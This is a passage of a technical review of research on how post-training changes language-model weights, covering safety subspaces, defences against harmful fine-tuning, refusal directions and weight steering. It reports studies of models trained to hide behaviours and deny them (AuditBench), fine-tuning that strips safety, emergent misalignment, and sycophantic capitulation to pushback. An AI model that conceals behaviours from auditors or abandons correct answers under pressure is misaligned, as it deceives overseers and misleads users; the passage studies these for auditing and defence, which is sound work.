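Ruscio and Thompson then gave the finished model 64 steps of supervised fine-tuning and, from that point, trained it in three separate ways for 128 steps each. The input-subspace score was 6.91 after continued training on Wikipedia text, 3.52 after more supervised fine-tuning, and 3.74 after preference training. The output matrices scored 1.42 in the prediction subspace in all three cases. They conclude that the pattern depends on the stage of training, not the objective, and that it holds for any training after the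 earliest part of pretraining.

This is good evidence that a high score in the input subspace does not indicate assistant behaviour. The differences between the three runs are harder to interpret. The run on Wikipedia text may have scored highest because the input subspace also came from Wikipedia text. The preference training barely worked, improving the model's preference for the better reply on only 46–55% of test pairs. The released models provide some of the missing evidence on preference training. In OLMo-2-7B, the query and key update from preference training alone scored 2.67. The combined update from both stages scored only 1.70, because the larger update from supervised fine-tuning outweighed the one from preference training.

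E5-Mistral-7B, a model fine-tuned to represent the meaning of texts as vectors, is an exception to the claim about output matrices. It had an RSF of 1.71 in the prediction subspace, so an objective applied late in training can still push updates to these matrices towards that subspace.

Reinforcement learning raises a broader doubt about whether the training objective affects where the weights change. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied models rewarded for answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and compared the leading singular directions of each weight matrix before and after training. Supervised fine-tuning rotated these directions substantially, while reinforcement learning hardly moved them. Preference-trained models resembled those trained with reinforcement learning. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) places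 another method, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on its own replies, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds that the main subspaces of activations also rotate less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning.

Some of this difference may come from the size of the updates, because a small update rotates a matrix's singular directions less, whatever its direction. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) found that reinforcement learning or preference training after supervised fine-tuning produced an update only 0.4–17% as large as the combined update from both stages. Size can't explain everything, though, because Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the weights that contribute most to a matrix's leading singular directions less often than chance would predict. Rounding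 exaggerates this effect, because a small change to a large weight can disappear when weights are stored at low precision.

The results can all be true because the studies use different reference directions. Ruscio and Thompson compare updates with the activations, while Zhu and colleagues compare them with the singular directions of the weights. An update can align with the main activation directions without aligning with the strongest singular directions of the matrix it changes. Ruscio and Thompson did not test reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, so their claim about objectives does not yet extend to it.

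One apparent conflict may come from a mismatch in starting models. Qi and colleagues report that supervised and reinforcement-learning versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had changed by nearly the same amount in nearly the same direction, but Zhu and colleagues found clear differences between the two. Zhu and colleagues list Qwen3-14B-Base as the starting point, while Qi and colleagues measured changes from Qwen3-14B, which had already gone through post-training. If both versions came from the base model, both changes measured by Qi and colleagues include the whole difference between Qwen's base and post-trained models, which would make them look alike.

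Zhu and colleagues also offer evidence that where training changes the weights depends more on the starting model than on what the model is trained to do. They compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same model but used different algorithms and data, including mathematics and code. Of the query weights in one layer that changed in at least one of two runs, 58% on average changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. When they rotated a layer's internal coordinates without changing what the layer computed, the overlap in that layer fell to chance. Two runs can therefore change many of the same weights without producing the same behaviour.

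### Singular values and singular vectors

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) compares whole weight matrices before and after post-training. It covers base models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each with an instruction-tuned version and a reasoning version trained on long solutions written by a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

The SVD of a weight matrix is $W=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ contains the output directions, $V$ the input directions, and $\Sigma$ the singular values. He and Cao found that post-training multiplied nearly all the singular values of a matrix by about the same factor. In the instruction-tuned versions, this factor was about 0.90 for the two Qwen2.5-Math models and 1.00 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. In the reasoning versions, it was 1.36–1.41 for the attention output matrices and 0.95–1.00 for the other matrices.

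The singular directions rotated, but the input and output directions rotated together. He and Cao summarise both changes as

$$W_{\text{post}}\approx(U_{\text{base}}Q)(\alpha\Sigma_{\text{base}})(V_{\text{base}}Q)^\top$$

where $\alpha$ is the scaling factor and $Q$ is the shared rotation.

They tested the scaling by replacing each post-trained model's singular values with those of its base model, multiplied by a rounded version of $\alpha$. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 85.6% on the school mathematics test GSM8K, compared with 85.1% before the replacement. As a control, they used singular values from a different base model, and accuracy fell to zero. But those values were on average 63–73% as large as the correct ones, so the control changed the scale of the matrices as well as the pattern of the values.

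The reasoning version improved from 62.9% to 69.5%. The replacement shortened the average answer from 540 tokens to 427, so the improvement may have come from more answers finishing within He and Cao's 1,024-token limit rather than from better mathematics.

He and Cao tested the rotation by undoing it on one side of each attention matrix, and accuracy fell to zero on all four tests. They then applied the other side's rotation to the side they had changed. This brought the instruction-tuned model's accuracy on GSM8K back to 84.5%, but its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, recovered only to 41.3%, compared with 48.0% originally. They infer that the rotations encode the core of what the model learns in post-training.

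The experiment doesn't establish that. When two singular values are almost equal, a tiny update can rotate their directions a long way. Compare

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.01\\0.01&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrices differ by only 0.01 in two entries and map any input to nearly the same output. But the singular directions of the second are rotated by 32° from those of the first, on both the input and output sides. Undoing the rotation on only one side gives a matrix that turns every input by about 32°, which would break a model regardless of what it had learned from the update. The zero scores therefore show that input and output directions have to match, which was already true of the base model, rather than where a new behaviour is stored.

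Qi and colleagues used a more direct test. They wrote each update in terms of the base model's singular directions and split it into a part that changes the strength of existing input–output pairs, a part that connects inputs to different outputs, and a part that lies outside the matrix's original directions. When they removed the first part, the average score on five mathematics tests stayed within 4.3 points of the score with the full update in 24 of the 25 training stages that had improved the model's mathematical performance.

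The exception was the reasoning version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which He and Cao had also studied. Its score fell by 20.3 points, and it wrote "Wait" 172 times per answer, up from 46. It kept changing course without giving a final answer, so the lower score may partly reflect a failure to stop rather than a loss of mathematical skill. The two studies' results for this model are compatible because He and Cao kept the roughly 1.4-fold scaling of the attention output matrices, whereas removing the strength changes also removes that scaling. The overall scale may therefore matter even if the exact pattern of singular values does not.

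### Large changes can matter little

In most of Qi and colleagues' models, the strength changes made up at most about 1% of the update's squared size, so removing them was a weak test. A more informative control used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the strength changes made up a larger share. Removing them lowered performance by 4.3 points, but removing an equally large part of the update in a random direction lowered it by 15.2 points. So we can't tell from a component's size how much the model's performance depends on it.

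Ruscio and Thompson reached a similar conclusion by limiting which matrices could change. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains low-rank additions to them, and gave each version the same number of trainable parameters. Training all the matrices reduced the loss on new example replies by 0.248. Training only the query and key matrices achieved 83% of that reduction, while training only the output matrices or only the internal reads achieved about the full reduction. In every case, the model's ability to predict Wikipedia text changed by less than 1%.

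Query and key updates are the most concentrated in the input subspace, yet the model can learn nearly as well without them. A concentration of changes in one group of matrices is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour must be stored there. However, the test measured loss on example replies, which combines style, behaviour and knowledge, so it does not show whether a specific behaviour such as refusal could be learned equally well in any group.

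Which weights are trained within a matrix can matter more. When Zhu and colleagues let reinforcement learning change only the half of the weights that contribute most to the leading singular directions, training went worse than with any other selection they tried. Training the other half along with the smallest weights, about 70% of the total, came close to ordinary training.

Even inside a subspace that strongly affects the output, most directions may do little. In Pythia-410M, Ruscio and Thompson built a direction from the unembedding vectors of a set of words, such as the names of capitals and chemical elements. Halving the output matrices' contribution along it typically made the correct word 45 to 60 times less likely on prompts about those topics. Equally large edits along random directions in the prediction subspace changed that word's probability by at most about 2% on average.

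They also split the word direction into a part inside the prediction subspace and a part outside it. Editing along the inside part made the correct word 20 to 40 times less likely, but it doubled or tripled perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on unrelated text. Editing along the outside part made the word only about four times less likely, with almost no effect on other text. These edits suppress words rather than behaviours, and the small side effect applies only to text prediction. Testing for a safety subspace would require a similar intervention on refusals and a check of the model's other skills.

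## Can a behaviour be isolated in a weight update?

Some defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that safety training changes a small, identifiable part of a model's weights, which developers can then protect from later updates. *Editing models with task arithmetic* is an influential early example of treating a weight difference as a direction. It adds or subtracts the weight update from training on a task to change what a model does.

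In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety is geometrically distinct and whether harmful changes can be removed without reducing a model's skill. By safety they mean refusing harmful requests or answering them harmlessly, which is a behaviour rather than a style. They found no subspace specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

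### Building a candidate subspace

The study starts with the alignment update, $\Delta_A=W_A-W_0$, which is the released assistant model's weights minus the base model's. SVD orders the output directions of each matrix in this update by how much of the update they account for. The first $k$ directions form the columns of $U_k$ and span the candidate safety subspace, and $P_k=U_kU_k^\top$ projects onto it.

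Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned the assistant on new data, which gave a task update $\Delta_T$, and added only part of that update to the assistant's weights:

$$W_{\text{parallel}}=W_A+P_k\Delta_T,\qquad W_{\text{orthogonal}}=W_A+(I-P_k)\Delta_T$$

The parallel version keeps what lies inside the candidate subspace, and the orthogonal version keeps the rest. The energy-kept ratio is the share of the update's squared size that survives the parallel projection:

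$$\mathcal{E}_k=\frac{\lVert P_k\Delta_T\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Delta_T\rVert_F^2}$$

For example, suppose the candidate subspace is the first output axis and the task update has rows $(3,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The parallel version adds only the first row, and the orthogonal version adds only the second. The squared entries sum to 10 in the first row and 12 in the whole update, so the energy-kept ratio is 83%.

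A released assistant has learned much more than safety. To get an update more specific to safety, the team fine-tuned base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails, a dataset of answers labelled safe or unsafe, and repeated the procedure with that update. One control used $k$ directions drawn at random from the update's own singular directions, and another used $k$ directions from a random matrix.

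### Keeping or removing part of an update

In the first experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues trained the assistants separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 unsafe answers. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K and harmfulness by GPT-4o-mini's ratings of replies to harmful requests, from 1 (least harmful) to 5. The table shows the assistants' scores before and after each kind of training, and when only half of the directions were kept.

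| Model | Maths accuracy, before → after | Leading half | Random halves | Harmfulness, before → after | Leading half | Random halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 25% | 22–23% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34–3.37 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74–1.78 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.62–1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 76% | 74–75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48–1.53 |
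| Llama-2 7B | 20% → 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.09–2.15 |

For both the useful and the harmful update, the energy-kept ratio rose in proportion to $k$ and was about the same for the candidate subspace as for the controls. But the leading half had more effect than equally large random parts, on both mathematics and harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in the leading directions has a large effect, whatever the model is learning.

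The scores are less symmetrical than expected from this account. In Llama-2 7B, the leading half kept 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21–25% for the controls. It kept 60% of the gain in mathematics, compared with 50% for the controls, but that gap is only one percentage point of accuracy, small enough to be noise. Relative to the controls, the leading directions kept more of the rise in harmfulness than of the gain in mathematics in three of the five models. This could be a sign of safety-specific structure, but a judge's harmfulness ratings are hard to compare with accuracy in mathematics, and the pattern in Llama-2 disappeared when the training data also contained mathematics.

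The second experiment used that mixture, in which one fifth of the examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics, to test whether the orthogonal projection could remove the harm and keep the mathematics. The projection could not do this, and harmfulness and accuracy fell together as the team removed more directions. Removing the leading directions reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate in both cases.

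Two checks on the smaller Qwen models make it unlikely that the projections had damaged them. Scores on the general knowledge test MMLU stayed at 61–62% and 64–65%, and the models wrongly refused only 3–6% of harmless requests. Projecting one layer at a time in the smallest Qwen model did not separate safety from mathematics either. Results were similar for a Llama-3.2 1B model that the team had made safer with preference training.

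The shape of the matrices limits how much these projections can keep or remove. In Llama-2 7B, the first feed-forward matrices have 11,008 outputs but only 4,096 inputs, so their updates have at most 4,096 singular directions. If the study stored the matrices in the usual orientation, a projection onto 99% of those directions covers only 37% of the output space. This may be why keeping 99% of the directions gave a harmfulness score of 3.15 instead of the full 3.41. Removing 99% of them would also leave much of the update in place.

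The safety-only update is also a poor place to look for a refusal subspace because it taught the model so little refusal. Fine-tuning the Llama-2 7B base model on safe answers reduced its harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, whereas the released assistant scored 1.74.

### Comparing updates and activations

The leading directions of one update might simply be the wrong candidate. In the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared the main subspaces of the useful, harmful and alignment updates with one another. For two updates $V$ and $W$, they kept the fewest output directions that accounted for a chosen share of each update's squared size. With these directions as the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$, the mode subspace overlap is

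$$\text{MSO}(V,W)=\frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}$$

This is the same overlap as before, with a chance value of $\max(k_V,k_W)/d$ in a $d$-dimensional output space.

If safety had its own subspace, the alignment update and the harmful update should share it, since one adds refusals and the other removes them. All pairs overlapped more than chance predicts, but the alignment and harmful updates never overlapped the most in any layer of any model. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most in the main comparison. When the team used the safety-only update instead, it overlapped most with the useful update.

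The useful and harmful updates may overlap so much because they share a starting point, rather than because of anything about safety. Both began from the same assistant and used the same training settings, while the alignment update began from the base model. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement-learning runs from one model tend to change the same weights even when their data differ. A shared starting point can't explain why the safety-only and useful updates were so close, because those two began from different models.

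MSO is also insensitive to a small shared subspace. Suppose two updates each have 500 main directions in a 4,096-dimensional space and share only five, which control every refusal. If the other directions are random, the expected overlap is 0.130, compared with 0.122 if all of them were random. A difference that small would be easy to miss.

The fourth experiment applied the same measure to activations. The team gave the models 5,000 mathematics prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful sets, and recorded the activation at the last generated token. Activations from the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics prompts. In the smallest Qwen model, replacing the mathematics prompts with harmless prompts from a refusal dataset gave the same result.

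Two sets of activations can overlap strongly and still be easy to tell apart. In the first section's example of warm and curt replies, keeping 90% of each set's squared length would retain only the topic axis and give an overlap of 1, although the other coordinate separates the two sets perfectly. So the experiment shows that harmful and harmless prompts share their high-variance directions, but not whether a probe could read harmfulness from a lower-variance direction.

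Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along single activation directions can strongly affect refusals. Their claim is about the stricter idea of a stable subspace that is specific to safety, survives further training and can be edited without affecting usefulness.

### Is there a general learning subspace?

A much larger collection of updates gives some support to the idea that different kinds of training use the same directions. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, analysed 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B, each trained on a different instruction task. In every layer, most of the variation lay in 16 or fewer directions. Adapters rebuilt from these shared directions alone performed well, including on tasks not used to find the directions, while adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did far worse.

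The 500 tasks may still be separable. Each rebuilt adapter has its own coefficients, so two adapters can lie in the same 16-dimensional subspace and still be at right angles to each other. The directions outside this subspace could also matter for a behaviour that instruction tasks rarely involve, such as refusing. Kaushik and colleagues also do not prove the universality in their title. They derive conditions under which researchers could estimate a shared subspace accurately, but state that this theory does not prove that one exists in the networks they study.

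The same reasoning applies to Ponkshe and colleagues' projections. A quarter of the directions in a 4,096-dimensional space is 1,024. If keeping these directions increases both mathematical skill and harmfulness, the subspace they span is not specific to safety, but it could still contain a few refusal directions alongside others for mathematics.

Their smallest setting is more informative because it keeps only 1% of 4,096 directions, or about 40, which is few enough to reveal a behaviour concentrated in the strongest directions of the alignment update. In Llama-2 7B, keeping only the part of the harmful update in those directions raised harmfulness from 1.74 to 1.81, or 4% of the full increase. The harmful training therefore did not work mainly by reversing the strongest changes from alignment.

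But those strongest changes can still be what makes a model safe. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama-2-7B base model with preference data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They found that six was the smallest number of leading directions per matrix that, when added to the base model, made it about as safe as the complete update did.

Amplifying the update along those six directions also protected the model during later fine-tuning. After training on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, the original model gave harmful replies to 52% of harmful requests, and the amplified one to 7%. After training on GSM8K, amplification lowered the rate from 11% to 0%, and mathematical accuracy only from 37.1% to 36.5%. Amplifying all directions instead of the leading ones broke the model sooner. But with a third as much alignment data, amplification raised the rate of harmful replies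 after one kind of harmful fine-tuning from 69% to 81%.

Perin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning erodes safety by counteracting these leading directions, because the share of the total update inside the safety subspace fell after fine-tuning. But that share can fall while the part inside the subspace stays the same. Suppose the alignment update has length 3 inside the subspace and 4 outside it, so its total length is 5 and the share is 0.6. If fine-tuning adds 12 in a new direction perpendicular to both, the total length becomes 13 and the share drops to 0.23, although the part inside is still 3. Safety may then fail because other changes outweigh that part, or because the model no longer produces the activations that used to trigger a refusal.

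On this reading, the six directions and the failed projections do not conflict, because six directions can be enough to make a base model refuse even though harmful training works through others. Producing refusal also does not show that these directions affect only refusal. *LoX* also studied an update trained only on safety-related preference data, in which refusal is more likely to dominate than in a company's full post-training.

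*Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that training gradients from different refusal examples push the weights in almost the same direction, and that a single general example can replace a whole batch. This agreement alone can't show that the direction is specific to refusal, because a component common to all training would also make the gradients agree.

A behaviour can also lie in the weaker directions of a weight update. *Shortcuts in the Tail* examined classifiers that had learned to rely on misleading cues in their training data. Keeping only the leading directions of the updates reduced this reliance by up to a factor of five, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The paper suggests that the shortcuts occupy the weaker directions. If refusal did the same in some model, a search through the leading 1% of directions would miss it.

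Ponkshe and colleagues therefore show that several obvious ways of choosing a subspace fail to isolate safety. They do not rule out every linear subspace, because they test only those that account for large parts of particular updates. A behaviour could also depend on a nonlinear interaction between directions, which they leave for future work.

### What individual directions contain

An auditor can inspect a subspace's directions one at a time instead of testing the whole subspace for one behaviour. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) decomposed the weight updates of three released assistants from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. In every layer, they took the 20 leading output directions from each of the two matrices that write to the residual stream. They ran a million conversations through each assistant and had GPT-5.1 label each direction using the conversations at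 its two extremes.

The directions covered style, behaviour and capability. Refusal appeared in the labels of 5.5% of Llama's directions, 5.4% of Qwen's and 1.6% of OLMo's. Mathematics appeared in 5.3% of Llama's and 2.1% of Qwen's. Emoji appeared in 2.3% of Qwen's, but in at most 0.2% of the other models'. Qwen did use emoji most often, in 50% of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

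This fits with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that the leading directions together are not specific to safety, but it suggests that some individual directions have a narrower role. However, the labels are weak evidence of isolation. About half to two thirds of them mention multilingual text, so many directions may not have a clear topic. The labels are also based on the extremes, so they are a poor guide to how a direction affects ordinary replies. Finally, the singular directions of a matrix are perpendicular by construction, so a right angle between a refusal direction and an emoji direction in the same matrix is not evidence that the model separates the two behaviours.

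The labels don't closely match the training data either. Between 1.7% and 3.7% of OLMo's post-training examples were political, but none of its directions had a political label. Zhong and Raghunathan infer that training data on a topic need not change behaviour much, and recommend testing the model to confirm the labels.

Isolation seems easier when an update has only a few effects. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* replaces each weight difference with its single leading component, a method called SVD rank truncation. It tests this on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as giving one group of users only positive feedback. Each model had also learned not to admit to its behaviour. If the leading component held the behaviour and weaker ones held the denial, truncation would keep the behaviour and remove the denial, so the behaviour could be detected.

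In early tests of the method, an automated investigator received 15 replies from each truncated model and had ten guesses. It identified the behaviour in 85–98% of attempts when the model had learned it from documents describing it, but in only 18–38% when the model had learned it from example conversations. Before they were trained to deny the behaviour, the models trained on documents had also confessed more often, 59% of the time compared with 10.5%. Truncation may therefore have weakened the denial without isolating the behaviour. In a model trained to exploit 52 different biases, keeping only the leading component revealed none of them, and keeping two or three components revealed three biases.

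All the AuditBench models were trained with LoRA, while Ponkshe and colleagues trained every weight. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different singular value decompositions. A component that is easy to isolate in an adapter may therefore have no counterpart after full fine-tuning.

SVD may also be poor at finding what is specific to one behaviour. In *On the Representation Geometry of LoRA Model Merging*, Lu, Li and colleagues report that SVD mainly captures components shared across tasks. They combine it with CUR decomposition, which approximates a matrix from a selection of its columns and rows and better preserves changes specific to one task.

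### Subtracting one update from another

Contrastive weight steering removes the shared component by subtraction. It fine-tunes two copies of a model, one on replies that show a behaviour and one on replies that show the opposite, and subtracts their weights:

$$w=\theta_+-\theta_-$$

Adding a multiple of $w$ to the original model, or to another model fine-tuned from it, should then strengthen or weaken the behaviour. The developers produced the replies by asking a model simple questions under a system prompt that requested the trait or its opposite. They left the system prompt out of the training data, so each copy had to learn the trait rather than rely on the prompt.

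An invented example with three numbers shows why this can work when Ponkshe and colleagues' comparisons fail. Let the first number represent changes common to all fine-tuning, the second refusal and the third mathematics. The updates might then be:

- $(10,1,0)$ for training on refusals;
- $(10,-1,0)$ for training on harmful compliance;
- $(10,0,1)$ for training on mathematics.

The refusal update is more similar to the mathematics update (squared cosine 0.98) than to the update for the opposite behaviour, compliance (0.96). Ponkshe and colleagues found the same order with their safety-only updates. The leading direction of each update is close to the first axis, so neither keeping nor removing it can isolate refusal. But subtracting the compliance update from the refusal update gives $(0,2,0)$, which points exactly along the refusal direction.

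The cancellation depends on matched training. If the compliance run learned more and its update were $(12,-1,0)$, the difference would be $(-2,2,0)$, and the common component would still make up half of its squared length. None of Ponkshe and colleagues' four experiments used a matched contrast. Their harmful runs started from an assistant that had already learned to refuse, so subtracting the harmful update from the alignment update would not have given a clean contrast.

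The results for sycophancy suggest that the weight contrast captures the behaviour of giving way to a user, and not only wording. The developers compared weight steering with activation steering, which adds a persona vector, a difference of mean activations for the same trait. On questions unlike the training examples, activation steering was weak and weight steering worked better, particularly at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. A purely stylistic direction would have changed only how warmly the model agreed.

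The result was similar for a model trained on greatest common divisor problems. During training, users' suggested answers were always correct, so the model could score well by agreeing. In the test, the suggestions were always wrong, and weight steering again reduced the model's deference more effectively than activation steering.

In a third test, the developers trained a model never to refuse mathematics questions, then tried to make it refuse harmful requests worded as mathematics problems, using only examples of extremely harmful requests in other forms. Adding a weight contrast built from those examples worked, but activation steering with them did not. Including the examples in the training data also generalised surprisingly far, so weight subtraction may not always be worth the extra effort.

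Wang, Zhou and colleagues use a similar contrast for style in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*. They subtract the parameters of models trained on opposing styles and add an adjustable amount of the difference to a base model. To test directly whether style and behaviour are separate in the weights, researchers could build a style contrast and a behaviour contrast in one model, then measure the angle between them and how much each affects the other attribute.

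Weight contrasts can also help monitor training. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as risky investment tips, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The developers measured the cosine similarity between new updates and a contrast for "evil" behaviour. With a few exceptions, this similarity distinguished updates that had caused emergent misalignment from harmless ones, without the need to find a prompt that made the model misbehave. Contrasts from LoRA worked better for this than contrasts from full fine-tuning.

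The evidence that a weight update can isolate a behaviour is still limited. The tasks were simple, the comparison included only one method of activation steering, and the tests for side effects used only narrow multiple-choice questions. A contrast might therefore change sycophancy as intended but also affect open-ended writing, long conversations or skills the tests did not cover. Like a difference of mean activations, $w$ also captures any other difference between the two sets of replies, such as length or cheerfulness.

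### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Small, specialised training sets create a further problem for this kind of evidence. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 specialised models with the models they came from. Some had learned false facts, some gave bad advice, and one expressed a liking for cats. The team ran both models in each pair on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens.

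The averages showed what the model had learned, even though they came from unrelated text. Adding an average to the model's activations made it produce text resembling its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking began to write about cakes. An automated investigator with access to these results identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. Without them, it did so for 39%, even when it could question each model 50 times.

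Minder and colleagues suspect that the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's reflects overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's component, leaving the rest unchanged. This worsened predictions of the specialised training data in all three models tested. It improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them, as expected if the difference reflects overfitting. The exception was Gemma 3 1B, in which replacing activations along other directions was also disruptive.

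Mixing in unrelated text made the traces much weaker, even at one unrelated example for every ten specialised ones. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the investigator could no longer reliably identify the specialised subject. The models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also sometimes learned the false facts less well, so part of the trace may have disappeared because they had learned less. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace.

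Contrastive weight steering avoids part of this problem because both copies learn from answers to the same questions. A constant tendency to represent the subject of those questions should largely cancel, but a constant tendency to flatter would remain, even if the model would normally flatter only in some situations. The contrast could therefore show how to make a model flatter everyone without showing how an ordinary assistant decides when to flatter.

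## Does compliance have its own direction?

Compliance can mean accepting a request or giving way to pressure. A model does both when a user pleads for harmful help and it relents. But a model could refuse every dangerous request and still abandon a correct answer as soon as someone doubts it. If both kinds of compliance shared one direction, making a model less likely to abandon correct answers would also make it refuse more requests.

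In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that one direction isn't enough to explain refusal, and other later work has separated recognising that a request is harmful from refusing it.

### Refusing different kinds of request

Sharma and colleagues studied refusal in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual content, deception and against policy. They paired each request with an instruction favouring compliance and with one favouring refusal, and took the difference between the two activations as that request's contrast. The first two principal components of a category's contrasts span its rank-2 subspace.

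To measure the model's decision, the team asked it to begin with the word REFUSE or COMPLY and calculated the margin

$$\mu=\log P(\text{REFUSE})-\log P(\text{COMPLY})$$

A margin of 2 means REFUSE is about 7.4 times as likely as COMPLY. They then pooled the contrasts from all categories and ran PCA. The two components whose scores correlated most strongly with the margin span the decision subspace.

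A shared decision signal can make unrelated refusals look alike, because two planes with only the decision direction in common already have an overlap of 0.5. The team therefore removed the decision subspace from the contrasts and recomputed the category subspaces. The overlaps were then uneven, ranging at one layer of Gemma-2-9B from 0.06 between harmful requests and sexual content to 0.69 between deception and sexual content.

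Sharma and colleagues describe the overlap before this step as generally high, but their averages over the last 12 layers show this only for Llama:

| Model | Overlap before removal | Overlap after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.30 | 0.33 |

In Gemma and Mistral, the overlap was already below 0.5, the value one fully shared direction would produce, so there was no dominant common signal to remove. The difference in angles at the eighth layer from the output is consistent with this reading. Every category's plane in Llama came within 10° of the decision subspace, while the smallest angles in Gemma and Mistral were 35–80°.

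The low overlaps are not good evidence of separate subspaces either. When the team refitted each category's subspace to resampled examples at that layer, the overlap between versions of the same subspace averaged 0.69 in Llama, 0.40 in Gemma and 0.33 in Mistral. Between different categories, it was 0.54, 0.31 and 0.31, respectively. In Mistral, two estimates of one category's subspace were hardly more alike than the subspaces of two different categories.

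The method also subtracts the average contrast before running PCA. If two contrasts are $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, this leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The resulting subspace shows how the contrast varies between requests and can miss a direction that separates compliance from refusal in all of them.

### Why the side effects are uneven

The removal experiments tested whether one kind of refusal could change while the others stayed the same, and mostly it could not. In the three smaller models, removing one category's subspace changed the margin for the other categories, on average, 91–96% as much as the margin for its own. A rank of 1 gave weaker but more selective effects in Gemma, and a rank of 3 gave less selective ones.

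The effects were asymmetric because their size depended mainly on which subspace the team removed. In Gemma, removing the against-policy subspace changed the margin by 6.7–8.7 in every category, but removing the harmful subspace changed it by only 0.2–0.5.

A simple linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose the margin is $g\cdot h$, where $h$ is the activation and $g$ is a fixed vector. By the earlier formula, projecting out a unit direction $u$ changes the margin by $-(u\cdot h)(g\cdot u)$, which does not depend on the angle between $u$ and another category's direction. For example, let $g=(1,0)$, $h=(5,5)$, $u=(0.8,0.6)$ and $v=(0,1)$. The overlap between $u$ and $v$ is 0.36 in either order, but removing $u$ lowers the margin by 5.6 and removing $v$ leaves it unchanged. If all kinds of request score about equally along $u$, removing $u$ affects them all about equally, as in Gemma.

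Unsurprisingly, then, overlap predicted the effects poorly. The rank correlation between the two was 0.46 in Llama-3-8B, 0.31 in Mistral-7B and 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B. It was also positive in the larger Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, but Mistral-Small-24B, another larger model, showed a different pattern.

Sharma and colleagues propose that the angle to the decision subspace explains much of the rest, because removing subspaces close to it should have larger effects. Their results are mixed. In Gemma, the copyright subspace was the closest, at 37°, but removing it had less than half the effect of removing the deception subspace, which was at 75°. In Mistral, the deception subspace was the closest, but removing it had one of the smallest effects. In the linear model, the effect also depends on the activation's score along the removed direction, which this angle does not measure. A component can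 also correlate with the margin without influencing it.

The similar effects across categories suggest that different refusals feed into one comply-or-refuse decision, even where their subspaces differ. But the effects could also be similar because every category used the same two labels. An intervention that made the model favour the word COMPLY over REFUSE would change all the margins together, regardless of what the model would do in an ordinary reply.

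The team repeated the analysis for sycophancy, using statements about geography, history, mathematics, science and matters of opinion. The effects of interventions again spread across topics. After removing the decision signal, they found an overlap of 0.56–0.84 between mathematics and science, but only 0.10–0.44 between science and opinion. They never compared a refusal subspace with a sycophancy subspace, so we cannot tell from this study whether the two senses of compliance share one.

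### Giving up a correct answer

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction for giving in to pushback. They asked eight models 568 factual questions and then challenged the answers with four kinds of pushback, each worded five ways: expressing simple doubt, citing an authority, showing distress, and appealing to what other people think. They counted a model as giving in if it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

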